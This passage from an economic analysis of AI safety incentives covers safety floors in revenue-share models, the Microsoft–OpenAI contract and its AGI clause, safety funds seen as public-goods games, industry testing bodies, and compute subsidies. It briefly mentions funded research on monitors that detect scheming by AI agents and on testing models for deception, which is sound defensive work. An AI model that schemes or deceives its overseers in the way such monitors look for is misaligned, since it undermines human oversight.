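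Laufer and colleagues proved that, for every split that gives both firms a share of the revenue, some floor of this kind backfires. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the general developer's share is larger. They also let the firms bargain over δ after learning of a 0.49 floor and choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The general developer's share then rises from half to about 88%, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. Safety still drops to 0.49, though the general developer now does half of the work.

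A tougher floor on the specialist alone raises safety, but in the table it also eliminates the specialist's profit. Placing a floor on each firm works better. With floors of 0.5 and 1, both firms earn more than without regulation, and the product is as safe as a single owner would make it.

The firms could not reach this outcome by promising each other to do more. Once the general developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise and about 0.31 by breaking it and adding only 0.25. A legal floor removes that temptation, so both firms would be willing to pay something to have one. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. A contract that required safety work from each firm could have the same effect if each could check what the other had done.

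### What changes when the model maker bargains over fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a newer formal model and finds no such backfiring. In the model, one provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first pays for safety training, then negotiates a separate access fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the firms bear the direct cost of accidents, but the provider can charge them more for a safer AI because it is worth more to them.

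In each bargain, the provider recovers its running costs plus a fraction φ of the firm's gain from using the model. It pays the full cost of its safety training but collects only that fraction of the benefit. If the firms pay flat subscription fees and also do some safety training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. Here ρ measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firms' tasks. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests a quarter of that level. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to invest more, but they can't arrange this because each firm bargains with it separately.

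The form of the fee also affects how much the provider invests. A fee for each token, the unit of text that a model processes, raises the cost of every extra sale, so a firm loses more than the provider gains. With three firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a per-token fee lowers the provider's investment from a quarter of the best level to about a fifth. A flat subscription, like a flat entry fee to a pool, does not change the firms' sales decisions.

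The competing firms, by contrast, tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, since a safer product wins customers from rivals. Competition reduced safety in the race models because cutting corners helped a team win, whereas in Tsoy's model an accident costs the careless firm its own money. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

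The two models give different results for weak floors because the model maker is paid differently in each. Laufer and colleagues give the general developer a fixed share of sales, so it gains nothing by doing safety work that the specialist would have to do anyway. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after it has invested. A safer model lets its customers spend less to meet the floor, and the provider collects a fraction φ of what they save. A floor below the level the firms would choose therefore has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment. This suggests that a contract could avoid backfiring by paying the model maker for the safety costs it saves its customers, rather than only a fixed share of sales.

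In both models, a very strict floor can drive firms out of the market. Both assume perfect enforcement, and neither has been fitted to data from real contracts.

### When a developer can pay a penalty instead

A developer may prefer to break a rule and pay the fine. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, includes this option. In the paper, a developer pays a penalty if its model falls below a threshold of openness, meaning how much of the model it makes available to others. The developer can open the model just enough to comply, keep it closed and pay the penalty, or withdraw it from the market.

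A developer that opens its model loses some of its revenue share and pays to prepare the release, but it gains reputation and no longer has to run the model for every user. It complies with an openness requirement only if the penalty is at least as large as the net cost of opening the model. That cost grows with the amount of openness required, so a regulator that doubles the requirement must roughly double the penalty. If the penalty is too small, the model stays closed and both firms are worse off.

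The penalty also affects the revenue split, which in one example shifts from roughly equal to almost entirely in the general developer's favour, much as the 0.49 floor raised its share to 88%. A regulator that treats the existing split as fixed could therefore misjudge who will bear the cost of a rule. Qiu and colleagues find that compliance can benefit both firms when the general model is weak, but mostly moves profit from its developer to the specialist when it is strong. Their analysis leaves out the safety risks of releasing a powerful system, so it is better evidence about how developers respond to penalties than about whether openness is desirable.

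### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

The best-documented revenue share in the industry is between OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor, cloud supplier and customer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the payments ran in both directions until April 2026, with OpenAI paying Microsoft a share of its revenue and Microsoft paying OpenAI a share of its AI revenue. The companies have revised the terms twice since October 2025.

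| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments | Reported 20% of revenue, no ceiling | Same percentage, until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage, through 2030, up to a cap |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | An independent expert panel | No effect on the payments |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its AI revenue | Still payable | None |
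| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Open to challenge if OpenAI declared AGI | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

OpenAI has publicly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human, according to Fortune (2025).

The companies' announcements of these changes state neither the percentage nor the cap. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the cap at $38 billion.

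A 20% share of revenue takes a large part of the profit from extra sales. If OpenAI made 40 cents of profit on an extra dollar of sales, like the three invented labs, it would give up half of that profit. OpenAI also owes this share in years when it makes a loss. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates that OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026.

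The cap may weaken this effect well before the payments stop. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales. If sales count from April 2026, OpenAI would need to average about $40 billion of revenue a year to reach the cap by the end of 2030. PitchBook puts its first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, or about $23 billion a year, so the cap matters only if sales grow well beyond that. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap, an extra dollar of sales today makes it pay 20 cents sooner but does not increase the total it will pay.

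The contract also has to define which sales count, or OpenAI might have reduced its payments by selling through another cloud company. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, a joint statement (Microsoft, 2026) said that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's deals with other cloud providers. A pool among developers would need a similar rule to stop members from moving sales to outside partners.

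If the formal models are right, the end of Microsoft's payments gives OpenAI less reason to make its models safer for Microsoft's customers. When Microsoft builds a product on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the general developer and Microsoft the specialist. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a general developer that gets no share of the revenue (δ = 0) contributes nothing. The real effect should be much smaller, because OpenAI still has its own products and reputation to protect. OpenAI can also now offer all its products through any cloud provider, and in Tsoy's model a provider with more customers invests more in safety.

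### What each side stood to gain from the AGI clause

Before October 2025, OpenAI could decide on its own that it had reached AGI, which Fortune describes as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make the claim too early, based on one impressive model.

In October, Microsoft (2025) announced a revision that let an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year, verification a year earlier would reduce what it owed Microsoft by $6 billion. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would recover some of this through the value of its shares, and its net loss would be about $4.4 billion.

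The clause therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, or to argue for a loose definition of it, and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute any claim that OpenAI had reached it. The arrangement was the reverse of a windfall clause, since OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue at about the time its technology became most valuable.

Other terms made the incentives less one-sided. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and, according to TBPN Digest (2025), would include models developed after AGI. But Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, which gave it another reason to prefer delay. A declaration of AGI would also have lifted the compute limits on any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology, which gave it a reason to favour one.

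These are inferences from the terms. The February 2026 statement described the revenue share as unchanged, so the panel had not ended it by then. Public reports do not show that OpenAI made an early declaration to escape the payments, or that Microsoft obstructed one. They do show that Microsoft was reportedly concerned, and that the companies then negotiated a change in who would decide.

OpenAI also had good reasons to avoid a fight with Microsoft. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* describes a document in which OpenAI told investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. OpenAI called this a standard legal warning. The two companies did disagree over cloud sales, an issue separate from AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent research firm, says Microsoft hinted at disputing OpenAI's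 agreement with Amazon but took no legal action.

The April 2026 amendment removed AGI from the payment terms. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft and OpenAI's announcement, so neither company can change what OpenAI owes by arguing over whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft no longer risks losing the income because of an early AGI finding, but it has accepted a cap on the total and given up its exclusive licence. OpenAI benefits from the cap but has lost a possible early exit from the payments.

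### Comparable deals

The US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies received substantial equity and certain rights to share in revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to work with the developer exclusively. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

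In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Unlike a 20% revenue share, that sum does not rise with each dollar OpenAI earns, so it doesn't discourage extra sales in the same way. But it does require OpenAI to find a use for a great deal of computing power, and a developer that has already promised to pay for its compute saves less by slowing down. The commission's staff also warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Such information could help Amazon and Google judge how far they are ahead of or behind Anthropic.

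## Who pays into a common safety fund

Unlike a revenue-share contract, in which one firm collects what the other pays, a common safety fund tempts each developer to free-ride on the others' payments.

### Sixty cents lost on every dollar

Suppose that each dollar of shared safety research is worth 40 cents to each of the three invented labs, regardless of the lab's size. The dollar yields $1.20 in total, but the lab that contributes it gets back only 40 cents, a net loss of 60 cents. The table shows what each lab gains or loses if a contributor gives $100 million.

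| Who contributes | Fund | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $300 million | +$20 million | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| A and B | $200 million | −$20 million | −$20 million | +$80 million |
| A alone | $100 million | −$60 million | +$40 million | +$40 million |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lab is $60 million better off keeping its $100 million whatever the others do, so the fund again ends up empty. Economists call this a linear public-goods game because each dollar contributed has the same return however large the fund already is.

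### Why the largest lab pays most

The first few million dollars of safety research are probably worth more than the last few, so a large lab may pay for some of it alone. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian modelled this case in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), where people divide their income between themselves and a public good. If they all have the same tastes, everyone who contributes is left with the same amount, and anyone who started with less than that gives nothing.

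Suppose labs A, B and C have safety budgets of $600 million, $300 million and $100 million, and each gives to the fund until the money left for its own safety work is half the size of the fund. A then gives $375 million and B gives $75 million, which brings the fund to $450 million and leaves each of them with $225 million. C gives nothing because its $100 million is already less than half the fund. A holds 60% of the combined budgets but contributes 83% of the fund. Mancur Olson described this tendency in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and called it the exploitation of the great by the small.

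### When public money replaces private money

Now suppose the government taxes A and B $30 million each and puts the $60 million into the fund. Each lab treats the tax as a contribution it has already made and gives $30 million less, so the fund stays at $450 million.

| Source of the public money | Public money | A gives | B gives | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $375 million | $75 million | $450 million |
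| $30 million tax on each of A and B | $60 million | $345 million | $45 million | $450 million |
| $60 million tax on C | $60 million | $360 million | $60 million | $480 million |
| Taxpayers other than the labs | $60 million | $360 million | $60 million | $480 million |
| $150 million tax on B | $150 million | $350 million | 0 | $500 million |

Bergstrom and his co-authors proved that displacement is complete only if the tax falls entirely on contributors and takes no more from any of them than it was already giving. The tax on C fails the first condition, since C was giving nothing. The $150 million tax on B fails the second, since B was giving only $75 million. In both cases public money still displaces some private money, but the fund grows.

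For a required payment to reduce voluntary gifts by the same amount, the labs must also care only about the fund's total. A lab that gives partly for the publicity will cut its gift by less. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, James Andreoni taxed students and put the money into their group's common account. Their voluntary gifts fell by about 71 cents for each dollar of tax, while the theory predicted a full dollar.

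Matching contributions differs from adding a lump sum because the public money arrives only if a lab gives. In the linear example, a government that added a dollar to every dollar contributed would raise the contributor's return from 40 cents to 80 cents, which is still less than the dollar it gave. The government would have to add more than $1.50 per dollar for a lab to profit from giving.

### Funding targets and refunds

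A fund can also set a target and spend nothing until contributions reach it. Suppose the target is $300 million, which would buy research worth $120 million to each lab. If A and B have each paid $100 million, C gains $20 million by paying the remaining $100 million and nothing by refusing, so it pays. Full funding is now an equilibrium because the target can't be reached without C's contribution.

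An empty fund is also an equilibrium, because if nobody else gives, a lab would have to pay the whole $300 million to get $120 million of benefit. The labs' expectations of each other determine which of the two equilibria they reach. A cautious lab may hold back because it would lose $100 million if either of the others failed to pay.

A refund removes that risk. If each lab must pay either $100 million or nothing, a lab that pays can no longer end up worse off than one that doesn't. An assurance contract works the same way, binding its signers only if enough others sign. If the labs can choose how much to give, they may still argue over the split. C could offer just $62 million, knowing that A and B would still gain if they paid $119 million each to cover the rest. If all three hold out for a smaller share, the fund misses its target and everyone gets a refund.

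The labs must also believe that the fund will return their money. If A and B have paid $200 million and C has paid nothing, the fund's managers may want to spend the $200 million on useful research. If C expects them to, it has no reason to pay.

### What happens in the laboratory

People in public-goods experiments give more than the linear example predicts, at least at first. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token in the common account paid every member 0.4 tokens, the same return as in the example above. In groups that kept the same members and could not punish anyone, contributions began at around half of the tokens and fell to less than a fifth by the last round. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of earlier experiments found a similar pattern,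 with contributions usually starting at 40% to 60% and falling as the game went on.

One explanation is that many people will give only if others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half gave more when the others gave more, while about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Even those who gave more when others did tended to give slightly less than the others' average, so contributions fall over time.

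Funding targets help, but refunds have had mixed results. Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999) found that a refund made groups more likely to fund a project, especially when the target was high. In an earlier experiment, Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986) gave seven people $5 each and promised everyone $10 if enough of them (three or five, depending on the session) gave up their $5. Promising to return the money if the group failed hardly changed how many contributed. When the experimenters instead made non-contributors pay their $5 if the target was met, about nine in ten people contributed. In that experiment, the temptation to let others pay seems to have mattered more than the fear of wasting $5. But the successful version was partly compulsory, so it is weak evidence for a voluntary fund.

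The collective-risk game adds the risk of a disaster if the group misses its funding target. In an experiment on climate change by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), groups of six students received €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The target was €120 for the group, or €20 a person. If a group missed it, its members got no refund and lost all their remaining money with a known probability.

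| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Expected earnings if everyone gives €20 | Expected earnings if nobody gives | Groups that met the target | Average given by a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 | €118 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73 |

When the chance of loss was 90%, every group had a strong reason to reach the target, but half still failed after giving most of the money. When it was 10%, players earned more on average by taking the risk. Developers who think the danger of AI is that low might likewise find it unprofitable to meet an expensive target, even if people outside the industry would want them to.

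*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, tested whether groups contribute enough to avoid a shared loss when they don't know how much is needed. Groups of ten students could contribute up to 200 chips between them, and each player lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal probability, contributions fell sharply and groups almost always incurred the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

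Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the incentive to give. If the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, giving that chip saves the player €15. If the threshold is uncertain, one more chip within the possible range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver, while half of the chips cost €1 each. Nobody knows how much AI safety research would be enough, so developers are more like the players who failed. A fund can still set a definite budget target, but its members must then believe that missing it by a little would hurt them.

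### From students to companies

These experiments show that people often miss a target even when they understand the rules and would all gain by meeting it. The results cannot be used to predict how much Google or Anthropic would contribute. A handful of large firms can negotiate for months, sign contracts and watch each other's behaviour for years, which should make cooperation easier. But a manager has to justify a $100 million contribution to shareholders, while students who give out of fairness are spending small sums of their own.

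Labs also compete, so a lab may lose customers if its contribution helps a rival make a better product, whereas a student in the experiments loses nothing when another player gets richer. The experimenters also told students what each token would return. No lab can know that its next dollar of safety research will return 40 cents to it, and a lab that wants to pay less can always claim that the return is only 10 cents.

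### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest existing example of rival developers paying for shared safety research. Besides the four companies, its donors are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum gives no breakdown by donor, so it is unclear whether the largest company paid the most or how much of the money was philanthropic.

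The fund has paid out two rounds of grants. One project it supported was the Virology Capabilities Test, for which the research group SecureBio studied whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (2025). The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) reports that the second round gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. Apollo Research was funded to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was funded to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. This is largely research that helps every developer but that none of them can easily sell.

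The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, first ran the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that deal with urgent obstacles, and its December announcement mentioned no new contributions.

The sums are tiny compared with the donors' income. By PitchBook's estimate, OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 was about $10 million every four hours, as much as the entire fund. The second round of grants drew more than 100 proposals. Funding a hundred of them at the same average size would have cost about $45 million, less than a day of OpenAI's revenue, though many may not have deserved it. The donors could clearly have afforded a larger fund. Its size fits the free-riding model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the companies prefer to do safety research themselves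 and keep control of it.

Developers that don't pay into the fund can still use whatever its grantees publish. Neither Meta nor xAI is on the fund's list of donors, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* (2026) describes xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum.

A pool can avoid free riding if only its members receive the benefit. The Shared AI License Foundation, whose founding board members include Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, gives only its members a shared licence to patents on the basic technology of AI models. Members at every level pay $25,000 a year, with possible discounts for young companies, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. A safety fund can rarely exclude outsiders in this way, because safety research loses much of its value if rivals cannot use it.

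### Joint funds with governments

The Alignment Project, a larger fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, combines public, philanthropic and company money. The institute reports that the fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of what the new members added. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

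OpenAI gave £5.6 million after public money was already in the fund, so the public money did not deter the gift. Displacement is still possible, because OpenAI might otherwise have given more or spent the £5.6 million on similar research of its own. In the formal model, money from ordinary taxpayers displaces only part of the labs' contributions. The fund's growth is consistent with that, but £5.6 million is only about three hours of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI could equally well have given it for the sake of good relations with the British government.

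### A testing body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body that would test the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wrote that funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", but he did not suggest a sum or a rule for dividing it.

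That rule would determine how much each lab pays. Suppose the body cost $100 million a year, about ten times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. If the three invented labs paid equal shares of $33 million, the cost would be 0.06% of A's revenue and 0.33% of C's. If they paid in proportion to revenue, A would owe $60 million, B $30 million and C $10 million. Each lab would then pay a tenth of a cent on each additional dollar of revenue, too little to affect how fast any of them grew. Hassabis's proposal would exempt developers whose models fall below the frontier from testing. If they were also exempt from paying, C might owe nothing.

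Developers have more reason to pay for such a body than for a research fund, because part of the benefit is private. TechCentral reports that Hassabis told Axios being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". If passing the tests became a condition of selling in the United States, a developer that refused to take part would lose sales worth far more than its dues. The tests would still be a public good, since every lab gains from better ways to detect deception. It might be sensible to charge each lab for testing its own models and use common dues to pay for developing new tests.

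Industry funding may also make the testers too lenient. Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports complaints that FINRA favours the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than following the rules. This is testimony from another industry, and it does not measure the effect of FINRA's funding.

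Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, described a similar problem in AI, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The accord that developers signed at the White House leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Paying auditors from a common fund would make them less dependent on any one lab, though they could still depend on the labs as a group.

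In November 2026, a panel advising California's governor recommended that the state consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). It also recommended a surcharge on audit fees to help pay for a public computing service. Developers would have to pay the surcharge, so they could not free-ride, but it would make every extra audit more expensive. At a rate of 10%, for example, a lab considering a voluntary $1 million audit would pay $1.1 million. A levy on revenue would raise the same money without discouraging audits.

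The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is also based on FINRA. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and plan to run it without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not get enough support in the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says that the founders had not settled the membership rules or decided whether the body would test models itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models.

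If these three companies pay for standards that everyone can use, outsiders will benefit without paying, though they may not see the standards as a benefit. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of building a "cartel" under the cover of safety, Diena.lt reports. A company that pays for a standards body may gain influence over rules that its competitors will have to follow, which could make the three companies more willing to pay.

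### How SEMATECH changed its members' research

Companies that do pay into a pool may spend less on their own research. The best evidence comes from SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods after losing ground to Japanese rivals. It spent about $200 million a year, half of it from the federal government. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company reached the maximum at $1.5 billion of sales and owed nothing on sales beyond that, so the dues did not discourage the largest members from growing. Because of the minimum, a company with sales of $50 million paid 2% of them.

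In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers. They estimated that joining led members to cut their total research and development spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year, which was more than the consortium's whole budget. A fall in spending is what they expected if SEMATECH mainly saved companies from repeating each other's work. They expected spending to rise if it mainly got companies to pay for research that each would otherwise have left to the others.

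On this reading, the members gained from sharing and would probably have paid for it without a subsidy. SEMATECH did continue after federal funding ended in 1996. But companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other chipmakers in ways the comparison missed. Spending could have fallen either because research became more efficient or because some useful work stopped.

Labs that pay into an AI safety fund might cut their own safety spending. If three labs pay a total of $100 million into a fund and then cut their own safety spending by $150 million, total safety spending falls by $50 million. The labs lose little if the $150 million had paid for each of them to run its own version of the same test, but the fund's published research cannot replace engineers who examined each lab's own models before release.

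## What pooled or subsidised compute is used for

A lab that borrows chips from a common pool for safety research may cut its own work in that area, as SEMATECH's members did. This is easy because the same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or test an existing one for dangerous behaviour. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool". The company can switch this capacity between research, model development, customers and its own staff.

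Money also moves easily between budgets, but it does not always buy chips quickly. According to the same filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and the company orders most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. A lab in this position may have to wait for chips if given a $100 million grant, whereas a loan of chips for safety work immediately frees some of the lab's own chips.

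### Ten borrowed units, two more for safety

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 10 of them for safety research, where it thinks 12 would be enough. A pool then lends it 10 more units for safety research only. The lab uses all 10 borrowed units for safety, keeps 2 of its own units on safety and moves the other 8 to capability research.

| Use | Before the loan | After the loan | Change |
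|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Customers | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Safety research | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The lab has kept to the terms of the loan, and an auditor who inspects the borrowed chips will find only safety experiments. But the compute the lab uses for the race has risen by four-fifths of the amount it borrowed. To detect this, the auditor would have to check how the lab used its own 100 units and estimate how it would have used them without the loan.

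This substitution is limited because a lab can't withdraw more compute from safety than it was using there. If the lab had used only 5 units for safety before, the loan would have raised its safety work by at least 5. According to Gan, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. A loan for safety work equal to a tenth of Anthropic's research compute would then exceed what it was already using for safety, so its safety work would have to increase.

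The hypothetical compute pool described earlier, to which each lab contributes a tenth of its compute, could achieve even less. If this lab's own safety teams used the 10 units it had contributed, the safety work would only move from one set of machines to another.

Foreign aid gives some evidence of how far such substitution goes. In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), Tarhan Feyzioglu, Vinaya Swaroop and Min Zhu found that governments that received loans for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending in those areas, while loans for transport and communications went where the lenders intended. Although these results are about government budgets, they suggest that substitution is common but not universal.

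A lab's pledge of its own compute can also provide less than it appears to. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much compute. The pledged amount was also fixed, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the total grew. If a lab's compute doubles every year, 20% of its current compute will be only 2.5% of what it has in three years.

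### Cheaper compute for all labs, or for one

A pool or a government could also make compute cheaper without saying what it is for. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine this in a formal model. Each lab buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety. The two outputs are

p = BX_p^β and s = AX_s^α p^(−θ).

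Here X_p and X_s are the compute the lab uses for performance and for safety, and A and B measure how productive it is at each. The exponents β and α measure how fast performance and safety grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. θ can be negative where only safe products perform well in the market, as may be true of self-driving cars.

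The number s gives the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster causes every lab a loss.

Suppose cheaper compute leads a lab to double the compute it uses for both safety and performance. Its performance rises, which by itself makes safety harder, and its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α, β and θ are all 0.5, the factor is 1.19, and odds of four to one improve to about 4.8 to one. If θ is 1.5 instead, the factor is 0.84, and the odds worsen to about 3.4 to one.

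Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when labs choose their own purchases. With identical labs, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ exceeds α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. A general compute subsidy is therefore dangerous if safety research falls further behind as systems improve. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues point to some benchmarks on which safety improves steadily with compute, but there is much less evidence for this than for performance improving with compute.

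By contrast, a large enough discount for one lab leaves the others unable to compete, so the favoured lab can win easily and spend heavily on safety. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster can come as close to 100% as the subsidiser wants. But this works by ending the competition, so rivals would be unlikely to join a pool for this purpose. It also assumes that the favoured lab cares only about winning. A lab that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake would keep trying to build one even without competition.

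A small discount for one lab can reduce safety, because the others may cut corners to keep up. If θ is fairly high, it is usually better to subsidise the more productive lab, since helping the one behind brings the two closer together. If θ is low and every lab can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive lab. If θ is very high, it can be best to subsidise nobody.

Subsidising the less careful lab, meaning the one that fears a disaster less, left the world safer in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried. If the more careful lab gets the subsidy, its rival may take more risks to catch up. Subsidising the rival instead puts it under less pressure, and the careful lab won't sacrifice as much safety in response. These are patterns found by solving the model for many combinations of inputs, not general proofs.

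### A discount on safety compute alone

Jensen and colleagues did not examine a subsidy that only safety work could receive, but their equations can be used to calculate its effect. In the table, two identical labs can each cause a disaster in which both would lose as much as the prize is worth. Again α and β are 0.5, and θ is 1.5, so cheap compute for all uses does harm in this case. The compute figures are relative to what each lab uses at full price.

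| Price of compute | Capability compute | Safety compute | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 100 | 100 | 85.2% |
| Half price for every use | 175 | 208 | 84.5% |
| Half price for safety only | 126 | 182 | 86.7% |

When all compute is half price, the labs more than double their safety compute, but the world still becomes slightly less safe because the stronger systems are harder to control. A discount on safety compute alone makes the world safer, but it also leads each lab to use 26% more compute for capability, since a lower risk of disaster makes winning the race more likely to be worthwhile. With that much safety compute and no increase in capability compute, the chance of no disaster would have been 88.7%.

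A fixed-size loan of compute works differently from a discount. Labs in this model can buy all the compute they want at the going price, so a lab that already used more than 10 units for safety would respond to a 10-unit loan by buying 10 fewer. It would keep the money it saved, and its safety work would not change. A discount does change its behaviour, because it makes the next unit of safety compute cheaper. When chips are scarce, the lab in the earlier example does better to use its freed units for other work than to buy fewer.

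The discount works only if someone can tell safety compute from capability compute. If labs can label capability compute as safety compute, they in effect get everything at half price. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, and some work is both. For example, safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and the technique also helped turn language models into popular products.

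Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that price changes alone are not especially promising, and that a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. A tax credit is another way to reward only safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose one for AI safety research, along with rules to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which could make it easier to pass in a country that wants to win the race. In the calculation above, though, keeping capability research profitable also lets the labs speed up.

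### More compute for every firm

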